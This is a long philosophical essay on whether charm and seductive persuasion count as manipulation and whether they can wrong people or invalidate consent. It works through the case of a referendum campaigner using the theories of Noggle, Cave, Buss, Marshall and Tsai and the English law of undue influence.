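A third version is much harder on her. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation perverts the way a person makes decisions without interfering with her options. If that means adding any influence other than reasons, then charm is manipulation, except where a listener has grounds to treat it as evidence. But the photograph of the lung and the interview suit would also be manipulation, as would many appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask someone to imagine being on the receiving end. A defender of this version can exclude some of these cases by allowing that emotions can be rational, since fear is a sensible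 response to lung cancer. The defender then has to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

Massimo Renzo (2025) avoids this problem by arguing that manipulators use reason rather than bypass it. On his account, a manipulator exploits someone's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to them badly, so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. A campaigner who tries to get people to vote for a plan because they find her charming would be manipulating them even if the plan were excellent. But it is hard to say which reasons count. A voter in a rainy district might have good selfish reasons to vote Yes and good moral reasons to vote No, and a campaigner who appeals to the selfish ones could be helping him respond to his reasons or hindering him.

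### Tricking people

Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) defines manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", meaning the choice she would otherwise have made. If Goodin is right, all manipulation involves deception and the third step of the argument holds. But his definition leaves out nagging, and Noggle sees nothing deceptive in the Daisy advertisement's appeal to fear. Noggle also mentions the human tendency to follow the crowd, which Jim Jones exploited in his People's Temple without needing to deceive anyone.

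Other philosophers still treat manipulation as a kind of trick but don't require a false belief. Noggle argued in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Anne Barnhill's version adds that falling short is typically against the target's interests. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

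These broader theories explain Iago's manipulation well, because he gives Othello both a false belief about his wife and a jealous rage that would be excessive even if the belief were true. They also count the mother's behavior at Christmas as manipulation if her son has nothing to feel guilty about. They don't count the photograph of the lung, because the fear it causes is in proportion to the danger.

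The campaigner may also have manipulated voters without deceiving them. She talks mostly about pipes, and eight months of talk about leaks could leave voters thinking about the aquifer far less than they should, even if they have all heard about it and believe nothing false about it. On Noggle's 1996 theory, that would be manipulation if she were trying to cause this.

Whether someone is manipulating others can depend on whose standards apply. Mills and the 1996 paper use the manipulator's own. If the campaigner honestly thinks that the engineers are exaggerating and that the pipes are what matters, she isn't manipulating anyone. Under Jason Hanna's objective standard, she could still be manipulating people, because the engineers were right. Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The objective standard seems harsh, because an honest advocate who was wrong about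 what mattered could have manipulated everyone she convinced. The manipulator's own standard is awkward in politics because, as Noggle points out, dozens of people may work on one advertisement and may disagree about whether its reasons are good.

Theories that define manipulation as trickery still don't seem to cover charm itself. The host who lends her van knows she is doing it because she likes her guest, and if he really is good company, she isn't mistaken to like him. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists charm offensives, along with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, as tactics that don't seem to involve trickery.

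### Putting pressure on people

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor whose patient needs a drug. He makes it clear that he will be upset if she refuses, instead of convincing her with reasons or coercing her. She isn't convinced that taking the drug is best, but she finds it awkward to resist him and wants to stay on good terms, so she takes it. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation. Joel Feinberg places manipulation on a scale of force, well below coercion. Marcia Baron and Allen Wood also discuss manipulation that works by pressure.

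Most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. It can't be the only way, because it plays no part in what the surgeon does, or in most of what Iago does. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Faden and her colleagues also count forms of deception, indoctrination and seduction as manipulative. But pressure covers the cases that trickery misses, such as nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which all make refusing unpleasant.

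Charm becomes pressure when it also makes refusing unpleasant. A patient who takes a drug to please her doctor is in a similar position to a host who would feel awful about refusing a nice guest. Voters have more protection than the host because their ballots are secret. A man who couldn't bear to disappoint a campaigner to her face can still vote No without her knowing.

So pressure is a weaker objection to the argument than the example of the whining child suggested. A defender can amend the third step to say that the ordinary objections to influence are deception and pressure, with coercion as the extreme form of pressure. The amended step covers nagging and guilt trips, but neither objection applies to the campaigner, because she doesn't make anyone suffer for voting No.

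### The cases compared

The table applies the theories to all six cases. It uses the strict version of "non-rational influence", in which feelings never count as reasons, and the broad version of "trickery", which includes attention and emotion.

| Case | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming dinner guest | No, if the host can see what he is doing | Yes | No, if his warmth is real | Only if refusing would cost her something |
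| Mother's guilt trip | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| Photograph of a diseased lung | No | Yes | No, if the fear fits the danger | No |
| Interview suit | No | Yes | Only if the interviewer reads too much into it | No |
| "90 per cent survive" | Yes | Yes | Only if the patient takes the risk too lightly | No |
| Referendum campaigner | Mostly no | Yes, where liking her changed votes | Only if she draws attention or hope to the wrong things | Only if voters dread letting her down |

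None of the columns matches ordinary opinion very well. The only theory that clearly counts the charming guest as manipulative also counts the suit and the photograph. The surgeon is manipulative if manipulation requires hidden influence, but not if it requires pressure, which may be why people still argue about whether doctors may choose the more encouraging figure.

### A sound argument with a deadly purpose

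Moti Gorin argues that you can manipulate someone by giving him only good reasons. In his example, James will inherit a large fortune if Jacques dies. James knows that Jacques believes in God and thinks that life without God would be meaningless and leave him no reason to go on living. James therefore gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, concludes that there is no God and promptly kills himself, as James had hoped.

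James relied on Jacques's reasoning rather than bypassing it, and his plan would have failed if Jacques had been unable to follow an argument. He didn't lie, because he believed his conclusion, and he didn't pressure Jacques. If he nevertheless manipulated Jacques, then manipulation doesn't require bypassing reason, lying or threatening, which casts doubt on even the amended third step.

Someone who thinks that manipulators bypass reason can deny that James is one, and can still explain why his act was monstrous by pointing to the death he was trying to cause. A defender of the hidden-intention theory has a better reply, which is that Jacques didn't know why James had taken up theology. Suppose James had said at the start that he stood to inherit, and that he expected and hoped the arguments would drive Jacques to suicide. If Jacques had asked to hear them anyway, James would be just as cruel,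 but it would be odd to call him manipulative. Renzo could say that Jacques had good reasons to live and that James used Jacques's own reasoning to stop him from acting on them.

On a trickery theory, the fault lies in the step from atheism to suicide. James offers good reasons to stop believing in God, but he presumably doesn't think they are good reasons to die, and he lets Jacques treat them as if they were. That fits Mills's description of a bad reason in disguise. Someone who thinks all manipulation is deception can add that James deceived Jacques by silence, since he meant Jacques to go on believing that life without God is worthless. But these replies are weaker if James sincerely mentions that many atheists lead happy lives, knowing that Jacques will ignore him, because then he hides only his motive.

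Many readers would probably still say that he manipulated Jacques. The example doesn't count against pressure theories, because most of their defenders don't claim that all manipulation is pressure.

Gorin's case helps a critic of the campaigner less than it first seems to, because James is honest about everything except his motive, and she has no secret motive. She would resemble him more closely if she exploited a belief that voters already held. Suppose many voters had always assumed that private companies mend pipes faster, and the campaigner thought they were wrong. She could win their votes with true remarks about leaks and leave the assumption alone. She wouldn't have caused the false belief, but on Mills's theory she would be letting a bad reason pass as a good one.

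### Combined theories

Some philosophers say manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, since each covers cases that the other misses. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. He counts pressure as manipulation only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness they expect will make it irresistible. Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception, but peer pressure seems to be manipulation even when it involves no false beliefs. The either-or definition covers more cases than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation.

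Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* offers the explanation that manipulators get people to make mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Pressure produces a different mistake, *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The son at Christmas might still think he should take his holiday, and cancel it only to make the sighing stop. The publisher's description lists flattery and charm offensives as ordinary manipulation, so Noggle's current theory is meant to include at least some seductive persuasion. It would include a voter who thought the water plan unwise but couldn't resist pleasing the campaigner, though not obviously one who liked her, thought carefully about the plan and agreed with it.

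The claim about akrasia is the weak point, and Shlomo Cohen doubts it. A father who buys his child an ice cream because ten minutes of peace are worth the price doesn't seem to be acting against his better judgement, but the child has still nagged him into it.

Cohen thinks no strict definition will work. In his own 2025 book, he argues that influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles clear cases of manipulation. It matters whether the influencer exploits psychological vulnerabilities, how open he is, whether the effects are unwanted, and how far he departs from what people expect in the situation. The campaigner would probably fall in the middle, since she works on people's feelings but does it openly, and voters expect campaigners to be charming. This doesn't help her critics much, because Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad. For example, he counts it as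 manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. The dispute is continuing. The Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) includes a paper by each of them, and in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* the issue's editors, De Marco and Davies, promise commentaries by four other authors in March 2027.

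Michael Klenk looks at the influencer's attitude instead. He says that a manipulator is careless about whether his method shows people any reasons to do what he wants. A campaigner who would have been just as charming on behalf of a terrible plan may well be careless in this way, but a health authority that chose the photograph of the lung because it shows a real danger is not.

Klenk's theory also helps with machines, which may not have intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever makes more of them vote for a certain candidate. It could end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A theory that requires a manipulator to knowingly offer bad reasons doesn't easily apply to it. If carelessness is enough for manipulation, we can call the system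 manipulative because it operates without regard to reasons, or because its designers took too little care to prevent this.

### Theories designed for politics

The political theorist Keith Dowding approaches the problem from the other side, by describing persuasion that is neither coercive nor manipulative. In two papers, which Noggle summarises, he sets out four conditions:

1. The reasons that convinced the speaker are also the listener's reasons for accepting the claim.
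2. The speaker wants them to find the truth together, or to reach an agreement, and is willing to change her own mind.
3. If she arouses an emotion in the listener, the same thing aroused it in her.
4. The emotions she expresses are genuine.

These conditions help separate good emotional appeals from bad ones. Churchill's wartime speeches stirred emotions, but few would call them manipulative, and they satisfy the last two conditions if he felt the emotions he expressed and felt them for the reasons he gave. A politician fails them if he frightens voters about immigrant criminals when he actually fears that immigrants will become citizens and vote for his opponents.

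The campaigner also fails Dowding's conditions. She may sincerely hope the manager's plan works, but some people voted Yes because they liked her, and that can't be what convinced her. She also isn't trying to find the truth together with her audience, because the manager pays her to win, though hardly any campaigner meets that condition. Dowding presents meeting his conditions as enough to rule out manipulation, so failing them doesn't prove that someone is a manipulator. Some harmless persuasion fails them too. For example, an atheist who uses the Bible to persuade a Christian friend to give to charity relies on reasons she doesn't share.

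Under a later, more lenient version of the theory, which covers government policy as well as debate, a speaker avoids manipulation if and only if she meets two conditions. She must regard her reasons as suitable support for what she wants people to believe or do, even if other considerations matter more to her. She must also intend to give relevant, truthful information and not hide anything that bears on her intentions. A teetotaller can therefore recommend a local brewery's beer over a large brewery's without manipulating anyone. James still counts as a manipulator, because he doesn't think God's non-existence is a suitable reason for suicide.

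Under this version, the campaigner can talk about leaking pipes as long as she thinks they are a good reason to vote Yes. It is less clear whether she can use her charm. She might think that her warmth and stamina are fair evidence of her sincerity, and that sincerity should count for something. But if someone else's charm wouldn't persuade her to hand over her own town's water, and she relies on charm to persuade others, she is manipulating them. She also has to think honestly about what a voter would want to know, and most voters would want to know about the aquifer.

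Some political manipulation doesn't work on people's minds. William Riker described the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes about which planes to lease so that his own choice would win. Politicians who redraw electoral districts to suit their party do something similar, and Noggle points out that if this is manipulation, it should still be manipulation when they do it openly. Riker saw nothing wrong with the chairman's tactic, because no order of voting would have been neutral. A defender of the argument can set these examples aside, because they show that "manipulation" covers more than deception and coercion but not that winning people over can be manipulative.

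### Which theories include seductive persuasion

If manipulation has to be hidden, deceptive or a form of pressure, most seductive persuasion isn't manipulation. Under these theories, the suit and the photograph aren't manipulation either, but a critic who accepts one of them needs another objection to the campaigner. If all non-rational influence is manipulation, her charm counts, but so do the suit, the photograph, Churchill's speeches and the smiles of almost every candidate. Calling her a manipulator would then hardly be a criticism, because so many innocent people would be manipulators too.

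The theories of Mills and Klenk, and Dowding's later theory, count some seductive persuasion as manipulation while ruling out fewer acceptable cases. The photograph is acceptable on all three if the people who chose it did so because the danger is real. The man in the suit is acceptable if he thinks that dressing up is a fair sign of how much he wants the job, though a candidate who is only trying to dazzle the interviewer may not be. The photograph is also acceptable on Noggle's mistake theory, but whether the campaigner manipulates her listeners then depends on how each of them was persuaded, since she may have led some into a mistake while others simply agreed with her.

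A drawback of the narrower theories is that they don't condemn charm as such. If two campaigners gave the same speeches with the same warmth, then on these theories only one who knew she was using charm in place of reasons she didn't have would be manipulating anyone. The third step is false as first stated, because nagging and guilt trips are everyday counterexamples too. Whether the amended step fails in the campaigner's case depends on what she thought of the manager's plan and of her own appeal. A voter might be unable to tell, even knowing her employer, her aim and every fact about the aquifer.

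## Whether persuasion can wrong people it does not mislead

A campaigner's influence may wrong a voter whether or not we call it manipulation. Philosophers have looked for the wrong mainly in damage to a person's autonomy and in disrespect.

Take Martin, a retired teacher who used to believe that towns should run their own affairs even if they ran them badly. The campaigner came to his town often, and he grew fond of her. Over eight months he came to care more about whether the taps worked than about who controlled them. He has read the engineers' reports and believes nothing false about the plan. He voted Yes and is glad his views changed.

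### Endorsing a value and acquiring one

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to move one to act. He described two drug addicts with the same craving, one who hates it and wishes he didn't act on it, and another who is content to act on it. Neither can stop taking the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire that he has made his own. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers turned the idea into a theory of autonomy, which holds that people govern themselves when they act on desires that they also want to act on.

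By this standard Martin is autonomous. He wants to vote for whatever will mend the pipes, and he wants to be someone who cares about that more than about local pride. His neighbour Ruth thinks the plan is foolish, votes Yes because she can't bear to disappoint the campaigner, and despises herself for it. Ruth isn't autonomous, because she acts on a desire she would rather have resisted. The campaigner used the same charm on both of them, and on this theory she did less damage to Martin, whom she won over more completely. That ought to worry anyone who hopes the theory will protect people from persuaders. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, holding that if someone identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter what caused him to have it or to identify with it.

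Gerald Dworkin also explained autonomy by higher-order desires, but he thought endorsement wasn't enough. He added a condition he called *procedural independence*, which requires people to reach their endorsement without influences, such as hypnosis, that subvert their ability to reflect. Martin's autonomy then depends on whether the campaigner's charm stopped him thinking critically or only gave him something pleasant to think about.

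John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) judges whether a desire is someone's own by how he came to have it. The desire is his if he didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if he had paid attention to that process. He must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of anything that inhibits his self-reflection. We could apply this test to Martin by showing him a film of all his meetings with the campaigner, including the evening when he stopped arguing because she had remembered his late wife's name. The value he acquired is his own if he doesn't object to how she persuaded him. But if he would have kept his distance had he noticed at the time, it isn't his, even though he endorses it today. One problem with this test is that Martin already has the new value and likes the campaigner when he watches the film. Christman's conditions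 would exclude his verdict if she had disabled his judgement, but they don't obviously exclude it when she has only won his sympathy.

Alfred Mele's historical condition is looser. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagines Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has long chosen to, and Beth, an equally talented colleague with other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now endorses her work as wholeheartedly as Ann does, but Mele denies that she is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life. Cave (2012), in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, notes that Christman requires some rationality and self-awareness in the way people acquire their motives, while Mele rules out only motives that others impose by evading or overwhelming people's capacity to manage their own motives. Martin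 had eight months in which to argue with the campaigner, reread the reports and talk to his friends, so on Mele's theory his new value is his own.

It would be hard to devise a theory on which Martin isn't autonomous without also implying that values most people are proud of aren't their own. Many people, for example, love poetry because they adored the teacher who read it to them. But Martin's autonomy doesn't settle whether the campaigner wronged him. If the dean's brainwashers had failed, Beth would still be autonomous, and she would still have good reason to be furious with them.

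### Buss's argument from courtship

Sarah Buss, in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), argues that people who object to manipulation and seduction shouldn't rest their case on autonomy. Her best-known example is courtship. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Nobody chooses on reasons alone, because influences that aren't reasons always play some part.
2. People who court each other use such influences deliberately. They feign indifference, hide their faults and choose the music.
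3. They have little alternative, because an open argument that one deserves to be loved rarely makes anyone fall in love.
4. People who fall in love this way still govern their own lives.
5. So manipulation and seduction need not undermine autonomy.

The first premise is hard to deny but supports little by itself. Everyone also has some false beliefs, but that doesn't excuse lying. Cave makes a similar point about motives. From birth, we all acquire motives we didn't choose from our families and surroundings, but we can still distinguish planned changes of motive from accidental ones, just as we distinguish a planned drowning from an accidental one.

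Against the second and third premises, Cave says that some couples may get together without any manipulation, and that plain argument might work best for someone with good reason to be confident of her own merits. He doesn't rely on this, since such couples may be very rare. His main reply is that lovers' tricks mostly work by supplying reasons, real or apparent. Buss describes a suitor who acts fascinated by stories about an eccentric uncle with a talking parrot. The other person takes this as a sign of interest and warms to him. The reason he gave her is false, but she has still responded to a reason, and she can still reflect on her feelings and change them. This reply supports Buss's conclusion about ordinary courtship, and Cave denies only that the conclusion extends to every kind of seduction.

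The fourth premise treats autonomy over a whole life and autonomy in a single decision as the same thing. Ruth governs her life well in general, but on Frankfurt's theory she still cast one vote that wasn't autonomous. Courtship may also be a poor guide to politics. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, and most people would be disappointed to learn that someone had fallen in love with them after weighing the evidence, but not that a neighbour had decided how to vote that way.

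Buss thinks that seduction goes wrong when the people involved stop treating each other as equals. A bad seducer treats the woman he pursues as "a character in his plot" and forgets that she lives in the same world as he does. On this view, someone can be wronged without being deceived, coerced or deprived of any autonomy. It is harder to say whether the campaigner wrongs Martin in this way. She listens to him and answers his questions, but nothing he says will make her campaign for No.

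### Changing motives without giving reasons

Cave writes about sexual seduction, although people use the word more widely. LaChance Adams, in *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction*, applies it to politicians, advertisers and cult leaders. Cave starts from a scene in Neil Strauss's book *The Game*, in which Ross Jeffries, who teaches men to pick up women, demonstrates his method on an uninterested waitress. Jeffries asks her questions that make her remember feeling attracted to people. He links those feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, then uses these cues over dinner to attach the feelings to himself.

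The case is puzzling because Jeffries changes the waitress's motives without reasoning with her, and neither part of this is objectionable on its own. People change each other's motives whenever they argue about what to do, and foreplay arouses people without reasoning with them. Cave thinks the combination is the problem. He proposes that people should avoid threatening others' capacity to add, drop, reorder or keep their motives on the basis of reflection. Jeffries violates this principle because he gives the waitress a desire without giving her any belief that would count in its favour. A seducer who finds out what the waitress likes and pretends to have it doesn't violate the principle, though he may be guilty of deceiving her.

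Cave applies the same principle to appeals that people don't consciously notice. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales at a cinema by flashing "Hungry? Eat popcorn" for a thirtieth of a second every five seconds during a film. The study was a hoax, but Australia, Britain and the United States banned the practice within a few years. Cave holds that other moral considerations can outweigh the principle, but that violating it always needs justifying.

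In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave argues that some seduction is prima facie immoral, meaning wrong unless something defeats the objection, even when it involves no force, fraud or exploitation of desperate circumstances. He is answering some sexual liberals, who hold that sex involving none of these is morally unproblematic. Their view is close to the claim that only deception and coercion are objectionable. If Cave is right about sex, a persuader could wrong voters in the same way. A campaign might play a much-loved tune whenever the manager's logo appeared, until the logo alone cheered people up. It would not have lied to or threatened anyone, but it would have changed people's motives without giving them a reason.

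The water campaigner does little of this. Martin likes her, but he also thinks that she is sincere and that reliable taps would be good, which are at least apparent reasons. Cave's principle also has a gap that favours her. In his example, Pat resolves to give up sex with Sam for a month to think about whether the relationship is a good idea, but Sam charms Pat until desire overwhelms the resolution. The principle doesn't apply because Sam only strengthened a motive Pat already had, although Cave expects most people to find something wrong with what Sam did. A voter is in much the same position if he meant to read the engineers' reports before making up his mind but got carried away at a rally about leaking pipes. Cave concludes that no single principle explains everything that is wrong with seduction.

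### When giving reasons is an intrusion

Charm may be suspect because it doesn't supply reasons, but Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that a campaigner who offers only reasons might also wrong people. Offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when distrust of that person's judgement motivates the offer, the offer conveys that distrust, and it intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to decide.

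In Tsai's example, which McKenna discusses, Claire is deciding between law school and graduate school in philosophy, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. The arguments may be good, and Claire may be rational to accept them. But she can't easily separate the force of the arguments from the pressure of hearing them from her father, and his timing keeps her from thinking the question through for herself. McKenna adds the example of a doctor who keeps explaining why a patient with a chronic condition should use a particular device. The doctor can't say much about what it is like to live with the device, and he controls which treatments the patient gets.

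Other philosophers reject some or all of this. Davis, in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable but thinks the wrong lies in acting against the other person's will. On that view, it matters a great deal whether Claire had asked her father to drop the subject. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, defends a theory of paternalism meant to explain why rational persuasion is not paternalistic. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues for a prima facie duty not to give up on persuading people because one distrusts them. Tsai and Galley could both be right, in which case an advocate with a low opinion of the voters can insult them either by lecturing them or by not trying to persuade them.

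Tsai's objection doesn't fit the campaigner well. Claire's career is mainly her own business, whereas Martin's vote affects everyone who drinks the water, so other citizens have some standing to argue with him about it. Paternalism also normally means interfering with someone for his own good, but the campaigner is working for the manager's good. The objection fits the engineers better if they think ordinary people can't be trusted with an aquifer and show it at public meetings.

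### Marshall on political persuasion

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall makes a broader charge that doesn't depend on the persuader starting with a low opinion of anyone. He calls himself "pro-persuasion" and thinks political persuasion is often justified. But he uses "persuasion" only for attempts to change beliefs significantly by getting people to appreciate reasons, so he is criticising the kind of influence that usually seems safest.

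Marshall makes two psychological assumptions. One is that people maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true. Dan Kahan, on whom Marshall draws, says that nothing an ordinary person does will affect the risk from climate change, but that holding the wrong view about it could badly hurt her standing among the people she depends on. For Marshall, maintaining a belief includes choosing what to pay attention to and whom to spend time with, so someone can form a belief on good evidence and later keep it to stay close to people who share it.

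Marshall also assumes that people take their political beliefs to show how well they reason, which is why a challenge to those beliefs stings. He says that "you don't know what you're talking about" would hurt him more in a conversation about Kant, whom he studies, than in one about baking. His first assumption has better evidence. A recent large replication found that social identity has a robust effect on how people evaluate evidence, though Marshall admits that personal reasons may be weak in many cases. He knows of no direct study of the second assumption and relies partly on a survey in which American liberals and conservatives tended to see each other as stupid more than wicked.

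If both assumptions hold, a persuader has three options, and Marshall finds something disrespectful in each. She can ignore what the belief does for the person who holds it. This is insensitive, because it interferes with something he is doing for a permissible purpose, such as keeping his friends. She can tell him what the purpose is, for instance that he worries about climate change mainly to fit in with other intellectuals. This is uncivil, because it attacks his opinion of himself as someone who follows the evidence. Or she can shape her message to get around his needs without mentioning them, which is manipulative.

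Marshall's main example of the third option is a method of door-to-door canvassing that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have tested. The canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters, because earlier research suggested that stories provoke less resistance than arguments. Marshall objects that canvassers appear open-minded although they have a fixed goal, and that they don't tell voters about the psychology behind their training. He treats persuasion as prima facie manipulative if it is misleading and the persuader sees the other person more as a psychological subject than as a fellow reasoner.

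A canvasser would not mislead people if she began by saying what she wanted them to believe and why she would be telling stories. Marshall thinks this openness would make her uncivil again, since she would be telling people that she had planned around their vanity. He also finds it plausible that treating people as psychological subjects can be manipulative even without deception. But his argument that the third option is disrespectful is weakest for a persuader who misleads nobody, as the water campaigner is supposed to be.

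Several things can defeat the charge of disrespect. Some remove the disrespect altogether, as fully informed and rational consent might, while others only outweigh it, so the persuader still owes the other person some repair, perhaps an apology. Marshall imagines a white supremacist who, about to drive to a convention, invites his liberal cousin to try to stop him. Even if she is justified in hiding his car keys, she may owe him an apology afterwards. The charge also weakens if the believer's purpose is itself immoral, if his beliefs directly harm others, or if he has already treated the persuader with contempt. Friends who have corrected each other for years can be blunt without being uncivil.

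Admitting that she too believes things for personal reasons doesn't help a persuader much. If she means it, she concedes that her own view doesn't rest mainly on evidence, and may be unable to argue for it in good faith. If she doesn't mean it, she is deceiving people. Marshall thinks she does better to aim lower, for example by trying to convince a climate sceptic only that there are some reasons to worry. She can also talk to people without trying to change their minds. The blues musician Daryl Davis approached the Ku Klux Klan leader Roger Kelly out of curiosity about his racism, and after years of conversation Kelly left the Klan.

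Applied to the referendum, Marshall's objection has the awkward result that it can restrain the engineers more than the campaigner. Many voters had no settled view about who should control the water before the campaigner arrived, so she wasn't threatening anything they needed. By polling day, some of them have made friends in the Yes campaign and are proud of having seen through the engineers' pessimism. Anyone who then tries to talk them out of voting Yes has to be insensitive, uncivil or manipulative. The objection protects a belief equally whether its owner grew up with it or recently picked it up from a charming stranger.

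### How far the objections reach

Cave thinks a good account of what is wrong with seduction shouldn't condemn activities that nearly everyone regards as innocent, and this is a fair test for the other objections too. Marshall's objection applies to almost anyone who argues about politics with a committed opponent. He avoids absurdity by making the charge weak, but a fault that the campaigner shares with her opponents, and with people who argue about politics at home, can't be what was specially wrong with her campaign. Buss's standard of equality seems right for lovers and friends, but hardly any candidate could meet it. Tsai's three conditions are narrower, and a friend who gives advice when asked doesn't meet them. Cave's principle is narrower still, though it probably covers some campaign songs.

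Differences of degree help a little in separating wrongful persuasion from acceptable persuasion. Marshall accepts that beliefs can matter more or less to the people who hold them, and Peter's arguments would have been unobjectionable if he had made them once and stopped. But nobody has said how much pressure is too much, and residents of the same town may differ over whether ten visits from a campaigner are welcome.

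Considering the persuader's intentions narrows the objections further. Marshall does not fault someone who befriends an opponent during a long argument and accidentally makes him more willing to listen. Cave is concerned only with deliberate changes to someone's motives. If the campaigner is warm by nature and would be just as friendly to people who had already voted No, Martin has little to complain about. But if she looked up his wife's name in a file because research showed that widowers respond to it, he has a real grievance, even if she let him see the file. She would be using his grief to get his vote, which is close to what Buss objects to in a bad seducer.

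Scale makes some of these wrongs less likely and others more likely. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that the distance between state and citizen gives a paternalistic state an advantage over a paternalistic individual, partly because general laws don't single anyone out. The same reasoning suggests that a speech to a full hall doesn't insult any one listener the way Peter's lecture insults Claire. But a friend who sees that she has upset someone can stop, while a speaker addressing thousands can't adjust to each listener. The speaker could send different arguments to different people, but Mitchell argues that precise targeting can make a political campaign morally problematic even when it uses only rational persuasion, because a campaigner who chooses who sees which arguments is liable to mislead them.

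So a persuader can wrong people without misleading or threatening them, as Peter wrongs Claire and as a campaign would if it conditioned voters to love a logo. The third step of the argument is too narrow even after a defender has listed pressure alongside deception and coercion. The referendum campaign, as described, contains very little of either kind of wrong, and charm alone is neither. These objections also give a complaint only to people the campaigner tried to persuade, and not to a child in one of the poorest districts who never heard her speak but goes without water every summer.

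## When influence makes consent invalid

The fifth step of the argument is that a decision is legitimate and wrongs nobody if the consent behind it is valid. A referendum also raises questions about majority rule, so it is easier to begin with one person. Suppose a farmer called Elsie owns a well that supplies only her own farm, and the campaigner persuades her, without lies or threats, to give it to the manager permanently, for nothing. Elsie signs because she is fond of the campaigner.

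### What valid consent requires

Without Elsie's consent, the manager would be stealing her water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual conditions in medicine: consent must be informed, voluntary, and given by someone with the capacity to decide. A surgeon may not perform a substantial operation without such consent, even to help the patient, at least when nobody else is in serious danger.

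Elsie has capacity if she can follow what the deed does and weigh it up. She is informed if the manager has told her the important facts, including that she can never have the well back. But people can hear a fact without understanding it, and the philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum treat disclosure and understanding as separate requirements. A surgeon might explain a risk clearly to a patient who misunderstands him, or lie about it to a patient who already knows the truth. The understanding required may be fairly modest. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that even when someone's interests or preferences affect whether her consent is valid, she doesn't necessarily have to understand how. So Elsie might consent validly without working out how much she will miss the well in a dry summer.

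If Elsie has capacity and understands the deed, the remaining question is whether she signed voluntarily. In their work on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King place influences on a range from complete control to none, with coercion at the controlling end and persuasion by reasons at the other. Manipulation has no fixed place on this range. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes their view that some manipulative strategies are "as controlling as coercion or as noncontrolling as persuasion". They count some seduction as manipulative, but that alone doesn't make consent invalid, because a person can be influenced and still be free enough of control to consent.

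On this account, it matters how hard Elsie would have found it to refuse. If she enjoys the campaigner's visits but could easily have said no, her consent is valid. If she has become so dependent on the visits that she can't face losing them, it may not be. One difficulty is that the same charm might control a lonely farmer but not her busy neighbour, so a persuader can't tell whether consent is valid just by checking that her methods are respectable.

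### Undue influence

Courts have long had to decide cases like Elsie's. Under the English doctrine of *undue influence*, a court can undo a gift or contract. Lord Nicholls explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) that the common law at first gave relief only for blatant coercion such as violence. The courts of equity, which supplemented the common law, extended relief to other unacceptable kinds of persuasion. Some cases involve improper pressure, such as unlawful threats. In others, one person gains influence over another through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of that influence, perhaps without any obvious act of persuasion.

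The best-known case of influence through a relationship is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which Ridge describes in detail in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (2003). Miss Allcard joined the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work in London. She took a vow of poverty and gave everything she owned to the head of the order, Miss Skinner. The rules required members to treat their superior's voice as the voice of God, and Miss Allcard had promised not to seek advice from outsiders without permission. She later left to become a Roman Catholic, and some time afterwards sued to recover her property.

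The judges found that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard or put any pressure on her beyond that of the vows and rules. Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself, and most of the money had gone to charity with Miss Allcard's enthusiastic help. Even so, the Court of Appeal would have let Miss Allcard recover at least some of her property if she hadn't waited too long to sue. One of the three judges would have let her recover part of it despite the delay.

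Lord Nicholls wrote that influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will", and added that nobody could be more precise. But courts follow a fairly definite procedure when someone complains about influence through a relationship:

1. She shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her.
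2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.
3. The court then presumes undue influence unless the other party produces enough evidence that she acted freely.

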